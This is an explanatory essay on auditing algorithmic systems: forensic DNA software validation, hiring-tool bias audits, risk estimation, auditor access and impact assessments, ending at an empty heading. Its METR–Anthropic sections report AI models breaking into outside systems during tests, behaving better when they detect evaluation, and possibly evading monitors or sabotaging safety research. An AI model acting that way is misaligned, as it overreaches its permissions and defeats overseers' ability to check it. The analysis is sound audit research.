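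### DNA software and a loose standard

The pymetrics auditors had a specific threshold to test against. The crime laboratories in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* had a published standard but had to set any thresholds themselves, and they mostly did not.

When a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people, a laboratory may use probabilistic genotyping software to assess whether a suspect was one of them. The software calculates a likelihood ratio:

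likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the evidence if the suspect did not

A ratio of 1,000 means that the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if they did not. A false positive, meaning a high ratio for someone who did not contribute, could help convict an innocent person. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, report that it has been used in more than 690,000 cases.

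A laboratory must test the software itself before using it in real cases, and the study treats this internal validation as an audit. ASB 018, a standard that a forensic science body published in 2020, covers how to do it. The main aim is to find out which kinds of sample the software handles reliably, so that the laboratory uses it only on those. In two federal cases, judges excluded software results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had validated. In another, a judge treated compliance with standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

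The researchers obtained five validation reports for STRmix, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They concluded that all five could count as compliant with ASB 018 but fell short of its aims. They deliberately read every requirement as favourably to the laboratory as possible, to find the least a laboratory could do and still comply. No official assessor made these rulings. Only Maryland claimed to comply, and three of the reports predate the standard. The study is therefore good evidence of what the wording permits, but weaker evidence of how laboratories respond to it.

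The researchers organised their comparison by five of the audit stages that Ojewale and colleagues identified. The important omission at the scoping stage was the analyst, who must tell the software how many people contributed to the sample. Analysts often get this wrong. In New York's later validation, they underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed some true contributors. Palm Beach and Maryland avoided such errors by giving the software the correct number, which an analyst would not have in a real case. ASB 018 permits this because it covers accuracy and user inputs in separate requirements. A laboratory must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong count, but it can do both without measuring how accurate the results are when its own analysts do the counting.

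A laboratory also judges the software against its expectations. ASB 018 defines validation in terms of "predetermined specifications" but does not require anyone to write them down. Maryland's highest false positive rate was 1.3% and highest false negative rate was 16%, and the laboratory concluded the software had performed "as expected". It had set no limit beforehand, so it is hard to know what rate would have counted as a failure.

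The standard requires laboratories to perform "sufficient" studies but doesn't define the word. To measure how much results vary between runs on the same sample, Maryland used one four-person sample, while New York's later validation used eight samples with two to five contributors. All five laboratories tested accuracy only on DNA from one person, which is among the easiest material for the software, although the standard also allows simple two-person mixtures.

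None of the laboratories used the errors in their results to rule out any type of sample. New York wrote that its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". Colorado told its analysts to "exhibit caution". Some laboratories chose to report a middle band of likelihood ratios as inconclusive, such as those between 0.001 and 1,000, but a false positive with a likelihood ratio of a million falls outside that band. ASB 018 repeatedly mentions "limitations" but does not define the term or require laboratories to list any.

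The last stage is communication. The standard requires laboratories to document their validation, but uses softer language, "incumbent upon", for making the documents useful to outsiders. Several laboratories described their test samples as "varying" in the amount or mixture of DNA without giving full ranges. A defence expert might therefore be unable to find out whether the laboratory had tested a sample like the one in the case.

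The danger, according to the study, is that a judge may hear that a laboratory followed the standard and infer that the software works on the sample at hand, even though the laboratory may never have checked whether it does. The study does not trace a wrongful conviction to any of these gaps.

### Outside the tool

Even a demanding test of a tool may miss harm that arises from the way people use it. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) followed candidates through the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. An employer sends the agency a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the requirements into search terms. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial platform, receives a list of matching profiles and picks a shortlist. The employer then interviews people and decides. The software handles only two of these seven stages, the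 search and the list of results.

The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93, so an auditor who checked only these figures would have found nothing wrong.

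The shortlists were less even between women and men. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. There was no significant gap for the lowest-paid jobs, and women did slightly better than men for part-time ones. Women also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average, and such a gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The agency may never have reached them, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them when cleaning the data.

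Some of the disparity arose after the software searched for candidates. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but only 14.6% of those on shortlists. An auditor who examined only the list of matches would have missed this drop. In healthcare, women's share rose between the two stages. The analysts may not be to blame for the drop, because TalentClue ranks its results and the ranking may influence whom they choose.

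The agency could not determine what caused the disparities. It did not know how TalentClue matched or ranked people, and it kept no record of analysts' search terms, their reasons for rejecting candidates, or whether they had used the platform's filters for sex and age. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience, and 24% of records did not list gender. Galdón-Clavell therefore presents the disparities as differences in outcome and does not attribute them to the software, the analysts or the pool of candidates. The hiring figure is also somewhat uncertain because the agency did not systematically collect information on what happened after it sent out a shortlist.

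Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas performs audits, argues that a New York-style audit would have found this system non-discriminatory. New York might not have required an audit at all, because Barcelona's analysts use the system to search a bank of registered candidates, and Local Law 144 does not cover that use.

The result of an audit would also have depended on its date. The gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and less than 1.3 points in 2022. The narrower gap may reflect progress, but the overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which alone would have shrunk the gap in points.

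### What better standards would cure

The problems with pooling results across jobs are largely failures of particular standards, and better standards could fix them. A legislator could require a separate ratio for each job, a minimum number of applicants and a correction for multiple tests. The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule already assess each job separately. But many jobs have too few applicants to test. Bommasani and colleagues could test for adverse impact against Black applicants in fewer than half of the positions they studied, so an auditor would still need pooled figures for the rest.

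Better drafting would also fix much of what went wrong with ASB 018. A revised standard could make laboratories state which samples they intend to analyse, set their error limits in advance, test the software with their own analysts' estimates and list the samples they will not use it on. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* recommends this sort of detail about who must do what, without requiring the same error limit for every laboratory. But somebody still has to decide whether a false negative rate of 16% is tolerable, and a laboratory that sets its own limit can set a lenient one. The researchers want defence lawyers and others to help write such standards, because laboratories have reason to prefer rules that fit what they already do.

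In Barcelona, a wider standard could have required the agency to log its searches and to demand documentation from TalentClue before buying the service. An auditor could then have located the disparities more precisely, but would still have struggled to explain them without data on qualifications, and the agency still would not have seen how employers made the final choice. Repeated rejection across companies is even harder to address through a standard for individual employers, because each employer could comply fully. A regulator would need the vendor's records, and might then find that many of the people affected shared no trait that discrimination law protects.

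A standard also depends on the authority behind it. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which issues legal opinions for the US executive branch, concluded that the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Justice Department says the guidelines pressure employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability for unequal outcomes. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. Employers could still face claims over discriminatory effects (Daily Report, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, 2026), but their auditors would have a weaker basis for treating 0.8 as the threshold.

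Some harms would escape even a well-drafted fairness standard with firm legal backing. A harm may be too rare to appear in the test data, or the auditor may lack the access needed to find it. The tool may also be unfit for its purpose. Wilson and colleagues did not examine whether the pymetrics games predict job performance. A tool that rejected people at random would have an impact ratio close to 1 for any job with enough applicants, but it would turn away good candidates from every group.

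## How well can an audit measure the risk a system poses?

Risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. For a system with many users, the total is a sum over everybody exposed to it:

risk = sum over all people exposed of (probability of harm × severity of harm)

If everyone faces roughly the same probability p and severity s of harm, the total risk is roughly N × p × s, where N is the number of people. An impact ratio does not estimate risk in this sense because it includes neither the number of applicants nor how much a rejection harms them.

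Suppose a million people a year ask a health chatbot about their medicines, and an auditor finds that it gives the wrong dose in two answers out of 1,000. That makes 2,000 wrong answers a year, but not all of them will cause harm, because some people will check the packet. If one in twenty of those people takes the wrong dose, 100 people a year are affected, and if one in five does, 400 are. Testing the chatbot provides the error rate, but the auditor has to assume the share of people who follow the wrong advice or find it another way, such as by following up with users.

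An auditor can easily get the number of people exposed from the company's usage records, but would struggle to estimate it without them. Severity is mostly a matter of judgment. Doctors can tell an auditor how dangerous a particular overdose is, but no test of the software can settle how many upset stomachs are as bad as one death. The sum also hides who bears the risk, much as pooled hiring figures hid adverse impact in particular jobs.

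### What a clean test rules out

Likelihood is the part of the sum that auditors measure best, provided the failure is common enough to turn up in testing. Let p be the true rate at which the chatbot gives a dangerous answer, and n the number of independent tests. The chance that the auditor sees no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can then work out how high p could be before the chance of a clean result fell below the conventional 5%:

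(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers, though the true number may be much lower, or zero. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need three million tests without a dangerous answer.

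The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the grader, whether a person or another AI model, notices only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/n. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. An auditor can produce 3,000 tests by writing 100 scenarios and wording each of them 30 ways. But if the chatbot treats every version of a scenario alike, the auditor has effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. Assurance is also weak for small groups of users when few tests cover them. If only 60 of the 3,000 questions were in Spanish, the bound for Spanish speakers is 5%.

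Sampling poses a different problem for auditors who want to know what a model can do rather than how often it fails. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR could not set the bound and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

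### Tests and real use

Even three million tests without a failure would bound the failure rate only for questions like those tested. Suppose 1% of real users ask about combining two particular medicines, the chatbot gets 10% of those answers dangerously wrong, and the auditor's question bank contains no such questions. The failure rate in use is 0.01 × 0.10, or 1 in 1,000, but the auditor would not find these failures however many questions they drew from the bank.

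The natural remedy is to sample from real use, but this is difficult. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examines how auditors could sample posts on large online platforms. Auditors who sample after moderation can see what the moderators missed but not what they removed. For example, researchers who collected posts through X's data service got nothing from banned accounts. The platform may not have a perfect reference sample either, partly because people disagree about which posts break the law or the rules. Before a system is in use, there are no real cases to sample, so the auditor has to guess what users will do.

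Some users will also try to cause failures. A person who wants forbidden advice may try fifty phrasings until one works, so the failure rate for a random question is a poor guide to that person's chances of getting it.

Advanced models are also harder to audit because they may detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, even thousands of clean results could be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

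### What each level of access adds

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and writers on auditing still use their distinctions between types of access. Diakopoulos, for example, treats black-box access as the minimum. He distinguishes it from white-box access, which covers the model's parameters and source code, among other things, and from "outside-the-box" access to the model's context, including its training data.

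With black-box access, an auditor of the résumé-scoring tool could submit matched résumés and measure how much a gap in employment lowers the score. The auditor would not learn why the tool penalises gaps, or how it treats kinds of résumé that nobody thought to submit. An auditor with limited time may also depend heavily on the company's own measurements. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it could query the model and read its written reasoning for ten business days. It used this access for a small number of tests and based its assessment mainly on background information and on what Anthropic supplied, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

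An auditor who has the parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, can run experiments that are impossible through queries alone. Diakopoulos gives the example of retraining a language model slightly to see whether its guardrails survive. An auditor can also use the parameters to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is more efficient than guessing. But a successful search shows only that a failure is possible. The input may be a string of characters that no user would type, so the auditor still doesn't know the probability p in the risk calculation.

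Training data can help explain a result. They might show that the hiring tool learned from the decisions of managers who favoured men, or that a chatbot had already seen the test questions, so its high score may reflect memory. The training process matters too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, notes that companies report their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. An auditor who can query only the finished model would struggle to find out.

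Internal records are the best source on what a system has done, although a company may not know which of its records matter. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else of similar severity.

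An outsider with black-box access could not have found any of these incidents. But the records do not give a usable failure rate. Dividing four by 481 million would produce a tiny, meaningless number, because the wider search included many transcripts unrelated to hacking.

An auditor can remain uncertain even with more access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw extensive private evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure what to make of it. Readers cannot interpret the evidence for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

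### Answering the auditor differently

All of this assumes that the auditor is examining the system other people use. In 2025 Reuters reported on Meta's response to Japanese regulators who were looking for scam advertisements in its Ad Library, a public search tool. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) recounts that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. This made Meta appear compliant to the regulators, though it had not adopted systematic filtering. A company can also spoil a study without intending to. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, which damaged the researchers' results, whatever the reason for the change.

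Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, formalize the problem that a platform may run one model for its users but give an auditor answers that a different model would have produced. The auditor sees only the answers given to it and has to decide whether they are fair and whether they are honest. A fairness measure such as a gap in selection rates can settle only whether they are fair.

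A platform may need to falsify only a few answers to mislead an audit. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit with 400 queries, 200 about each of two groups, two altered answers are enough to hide a gap of one percentage point, because each shifts a group's rate by half a point. An auditor could secretly compare some answers with those the platform gives the public, but 20 such checks would have only about a 10% chance of catching an altered answer.

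Prior knowledge helps more if it tells the auditor what honest answers should look like overall. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues analyze an auditor who has a set of cases with known correct answers, such as posts that a fair moderator would certainly allow. A platform that alters too many of its answers will make more mistakes on these cases than a competent model should. They prove that this check is useless if the platform knows exactly what the auditor expects, because the platform can then find answers that look both fair and honest. If the auditor keeps the cases private, the platform can still hide some unfairness, but the more it hides, the more it risks detection.

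The setting assumes, pessimistically, that the platform recognises every audit query and sees them all before answering and, optimistically, that the auditor's expectations are accurate. Since the evidence consists of proofs and simulated audits, it shows what a dishonest company could get away with but doesn't measure how many companies cheat. Godinot and colleagues propose a complementary defence, in which the platform must answer many more queries than the auditor will use, and cryptography prevents it from learning which ones those are. A regulator would need the power to impose this procedure.

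Auditors can avoid part of the problem by collecting answers the platform has already given. Diakopoulos recommends data donated by real users over data from simulated ones, because it better represents people's experience. Donated data should also be harder to manipulate, since the platform usually produced it before it knew an auditor would read it. But the donors are volunteers and may not resemble other users.

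### After the audit

The rule of three applies only to the version of the system the auditor tested and the people using it at the time. A vendor may update the software the following week, or an employer may start using a graduate recruitment tool to hire warehouse staff. The system can also stay the same while the world changes, which engineers call drift. For example, a tool that learned to score fluent cover letters highly would become less informative once most applicants had a chatbot write theirs. A yearly audit might not detect any of these changes for eleven months.

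Auditors can examine a system before, during or after its introduction. Diakopoulos notes that later audits may respond to an event, follow a timetable or run continuously. In a continuous audit, software checks the system's records as they accumulate and alerts somebody when a measure crosses a threshold. This works well for frequent events. An employer that screens 10,000 people a week would soon notice if women's selection rate dropped by a third after an update, provided it knew the applicants' sex, which many New York employers did not.

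The wait is longer for rare events. Suppose the health chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day and gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000. The auditor should expect three dangerous answers in a 30-day month. If an update doubles the rate, the expected number rises to six, but the old rate would also produce six or more by chance in about one month in twelve. The auditor would need several months of data to be confident that anything had changed, and people would be getting the extra dangerous answers in the meantime. Monitoring that relies on observing failures is of little use when the harm is catastrophic.

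A continuous audit also covers only what its designers chose to measure and what the records contain. The hiring tool's logs would not include people who heard about the tool and decided not to apply. The monitoring can also break down. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had previously missed, in a classifier (an automated filter). Anthropic then retroactively judged one category of risk from chemical and biological weapons to be worse than it had before.

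A steady trend does not guarantee warning of a sudden change. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that capabilities and tendencies relevant to safety might change suddenly as models grow. A continuous audit of the current model would not necessarily detect this in advance, so the new model needs its own tests before anyone uses it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Auditors have almost no failures to count for the most severe risks. In one section of its report, Anthropic considers whether its models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims their developers did not intend. A misaligned model might sabotage safety research, plant flaws in code for a later model to exploit, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control. Anthropic frames the risk as expected harm, which again combines likelihood with severity. It divides the total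 according to whether the misalignment is already known, how many situations bring it out, and how severe it is.

Most of the values in Anthropic's risk report are words rather than numbers. It describes expected harm from known misalignment as "low", and severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing as "very unlikely". Anthropic rated the overall risk low as of July 15, 2026, up from very low in its previous report.

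Much of the argument depends on a claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, the fact that Anthropic found no catastrophic sabotage is somewhat reassuring, but otherwise the company might have found none even if it had occurred. The chatbot's auditor had the same problem with a grader who noticed only half of the dangerous answers, but the auditor knew that share and could correct for it.

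Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report when they wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced for a METR team in October. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

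The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. Their agreement with the rating therefore did not mean that Anthropic had ruled out misalignment, since a model could have bad aims but lack the skill to do catastrophic damage.

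A Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026) sets out some of the reviewers' reasons. Anthropic had used a benchmark of covert capabilities to estimate whether its models could evade its internal monitoring. The reviewers considered this a poor proxy because it left out some methods of evasion, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action is legitimate, and models had since used such methods in real incidents. Some incidents also seemed to belong to a category of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which cast doubt on its reasoning.

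Unlike the public version, the internal version included examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public evidence suggested. Access to internal records therefore improved their judgment, though it did not give them a probability.

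METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed judgement in May, when it reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its framing, and in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had been forced to rely on the report alone. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

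Such reviews also rely on judgment, so their value is open to question. Cotra thinks talk of verifying and auditing companies' safety claims may be premature, because companies seldom make claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. She wants the evidence to be public, since nobody can develop safety standards from judgments whose basis is hidden. Her argument is a good reason to distrust a bare rating of "low", but METR's review is still worth considering because its reviewers explained which parts of the argument they found weak. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that the rating depended more on the models' limitations than on the company's precautions.

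That distinction affects how long the rating will last, because safeguards might still work on a more capable model, whereas a limit on capability no longer applies once a model exceeds it. METR had already failed to find an upper bound for Mythos 5 with its own tasks, although other evidence suggested that the model's abilities were roughly on trend. The reviewers mainly recommended that Anthropic should add the ways AI could undermine the company's own safety decisions to its list of risks, and that it should have people act as attackers to test its monitoring end to end. Such a test would provide one of the missing numbers, the share of staged attempts that the monitoring catches, though a future model might try something the testers had not thought of.

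### Harms that resist measurement

Some harms are difficult to count even when they are common. Birhane and colleagues write that "some societal impacts of AI are not amenable to audits", and Diakopoulos adds that some effects become visible only over a long period. Recruiters who rely on a scoring tool for ten years may lose the ability to judge a résumé themselves. People who suspect that software is reading their posts may stop writing about politics. An auditor would need to know what these people would have done without the software, and to separate its influence from other causes. Auditors also have no agreed unit for comparing a loss of skill with a loss of free expression.

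A rough estimate can still be good enough to set priorities. Suppose the operator of a health chatbot has time to fix only one fault this month. An auditor estimates that wrong doses injure between 20 and 500 people a year, and that failing to ask about a certain allergy injures between one and ten, about equally badly. The operator should fix the doses first because the ranges, though wide, do not overlap. An auditor who refused to give any figure until it was more certain would have withheld useful information.

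The reply is sound but limited. If the second range were one to 50, the order would be unclear, and it might be sensible to spend some of the month gathering data. If the allergy cases were deaths and the wrong doses caused only nausea, the order would depend on how the operator weighed deaths against nausea. Ranking is hardest for harms with no estimate at all, such as the recruiters' lost skill. If the auditor leaves that harm out of the table, the operator will in effect treat it as zero, though probably everyone agrees that zero is wrong. The auditor can at least list the harm, leave its number blank and note what evidence would help to estimate it.

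## What does an impact assessment ask that a compliance audit does not?

Unlike a compliance audit, an impact assessment can end in a decision not to use the system. It is modeled on the environmental impact assessment. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst explains that the US National Environmental Policy Act made federal agencies describe a project's likely effects and the reasonable alternatives to it, publish a draft, and respond to public comments. Selbst sees two purposes in doing the same for algorithms. It would get developers "to think methodically about the details and potential impacts" while their systems are still easy to change, and it would leave a record of their decisions for regulators to learn from.

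### From purpose to later review

Suppose the employer in the earlier examples has not yet bought its résumé-scoring tool. The assessor first asks what the tool is for. If recruiters need three weeks to read 1,000 applications, and good candidates take other jobs in the meantime, the employer needs to hire faster. The assessor can then judge whether the tool is a sensible way to do that. If the employer had stated the purpose only as "to modernise hiring", nobody could say afterwards whether the tool had worked.

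The assessor then lists the people affected, including groups that no discrimination statute names, such as people who left work to care for a parent. For each group, the assessor considers what could go wrong compared with what would happen without the tool. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, calls an assessment "as much a thought experiment as an empirical endeavor" because this comparison is with an imagined world. Even the present is hard to describe, because the employer has probably never measured how often its recruiters reject the wrong people.

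The employer then considers alternatives to the tool, such as hiring a second recruiter, shortening the application form, or changing nothing. If it still prefers the tool, it has to choose safeguards, give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result, and have someone with authority approve or refuse the purchase. It also sets a date for a review.

New York's bias audit under Local Law 144 covers little of this.

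| Step | Question about the hiring tool | In a New York bias audit? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and need | What problem should the tool solve? | No |
| Affected groups | Who applies, and who might stop applying? | Only by sex and by race or ethnicity |
| Foreseeable harms | What could go wrong for each group? | Only unequal selection or scoring rates |
| Alternatives | Would a second recruiter do as well? | No |
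| Safeguards | When must a recruiter read the résumé? | No |
| Redress | How can a rejected applicant get a second look? | No |
| Decision | Who can refuse the purchase? | No |
| Later review | When will the employer check again, and what result would make it stop? | A yearly repeat, but no result that requires it to stop |

A more demanding standard could fill several of these gaps. For instance, a legislator could require an appeal procedure, and an auditor could check that it works. It is harder to check whether the system is needed and whether there are better alternatives, because the answers depend on what else this employer could do and how much it values speed. Selbst illustrates the problem with a satirical paper in which Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin apply auditing frameworks to an algorithm that chooses which elderly people to turn into food, and find it fair, accountable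 and transparent.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in February 2019 and has revised it since. It applies to federal agencies, whose officials must complete an online questionnaire before they build a system and again before it goes live. The 2020 version that Selbst describes had around 60 questions, mostly multiple choice, including ones about the officials' reasons for automating, the source of the data and the stakes of the decision. Each answer earns points, and the total places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels require stricter safeguards. Under the original directive, a person had to make the final decision at the two highest levels, and the Treasury Board had to approve any system at the highest level.

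A score is attractive because it keeps the officials who want a system from deciding for themselves which safeguards to adopt, but they still choose the answers, which may reveal little. Suppose a team reports that its hiring model uses personal data from a single source. Selbst notes that a reader would not learn why the team chose that source or whether it made the model more discriminatory. He would have the team describe its data, explain the choice and say what effects it expects. Metcalf and colleagues report that Canadian critics saw scored yes-or-no answers as a shallow form of accountability, because officials did not yet have to explain how the system worked.

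There is little evidence on compliance, and it isn't encouraging. Selbst cites a 2021 report in *The Globe and Mail* that, according to Canada's privacy commissioner, the Department of National Defence had skirted the federal rules when it used AI.

### Two assessments under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate procedures for the developer and the deployer of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes tools for hiring and for deciding who gets welfare. Before selling the system, the developer must check it against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. This check is called a conformity assessment, and the developer can often do it itself. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this search for compliance with the search for harm by outside researchers and civil society groups.

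The fundamental-rights impact assessment applies to certain deployers, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. According to *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), these deployers must describe how they will use the system, identify the groups affected, assess the risks, and arrange mitigation and redress. The Act encourages them to involve those groups only "where appropriate".

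Amsterdam would have to carry out such an assessment before using software to screen welfare applicants. A private employer buying the résumé-scoring tool generally would not, although the Act treats the tool as high-risk. Even a deployer that must do the assessment need not show that it considered alternatives, so it could complete every item without asking whether it needed the system.

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. Ragnedda and Ruiu report a political agreement to postpone them until standards and guidance are ready, so these assessments have no compliance record yet. The largest online platforms must separately assess risk under the Digital Services Act.

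### US federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, its data, its potential effects and its cost, and an official must accept the remaining risk. An agency that cannot comply is supposed to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

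These rules come closer than the EU's to requiring a judgment of whether a system is worthwhile, since officials must compare its benefits with its costs. However, the agency that wants the system makes that judgment, and the rules don't cover private companies. Metcalf and colleagues describe a 2019 bill in Congress that would have required large companies to assess their systems but let them keep the results private. Earlier federal experience also suggests that the quality of assessments will vary. Selbst cites research on two agencies that wrote vastly different privacy assessments of the same technology, radio-frequency identification chips.

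### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few organisations have assessed an algorithm as thoroughly as Amsterdam assessed Smart Check, or disclosed as much about it. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit them at home unannounced. According to a city official's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

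The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it did investigate. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million. Officials had reason to be careful, because national authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-benefit fraud. That scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

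The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and postcode. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness* lists assessments of data protection, human rights and ethics. The city also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved.

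The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input into the algorithm's design, but its members objected to treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. They also argued that processing everybody's data in this way was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and continued.

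### Who counts as wrongly flagged?

In May 2022 Amsterdam tested its first welfare fraud model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications the model had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship.

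| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag on a Dutch person was more often a mistake. The city chose the second measure, reasoning that needless investigations should burden each group equally.

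That choice constrained the others, because the measures are linked:

wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants = (flagged ÷ all applicants) × (wrongly flagged ÷ flagged)

For non-Dutch applicants, 53.0% × 33.3% gives 17.7%. If the city makes this product equal for two groups but still flags one group more often, the second factor must be lower for that group. The city could therefore meet its own definition of fairness and fail another that it had considered and rejected.

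Non-Western nationals were almost twice as likely as Western nationals to be wrongly flagged. The city reweighted the training data to correct this. Among past applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among those who had not. The gap almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

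But the city had corrected for nationality alone. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that they fared relatively worse after the change. The city had not tested for parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who was advising the city, warned in a letter that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

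### What happened in the pilot

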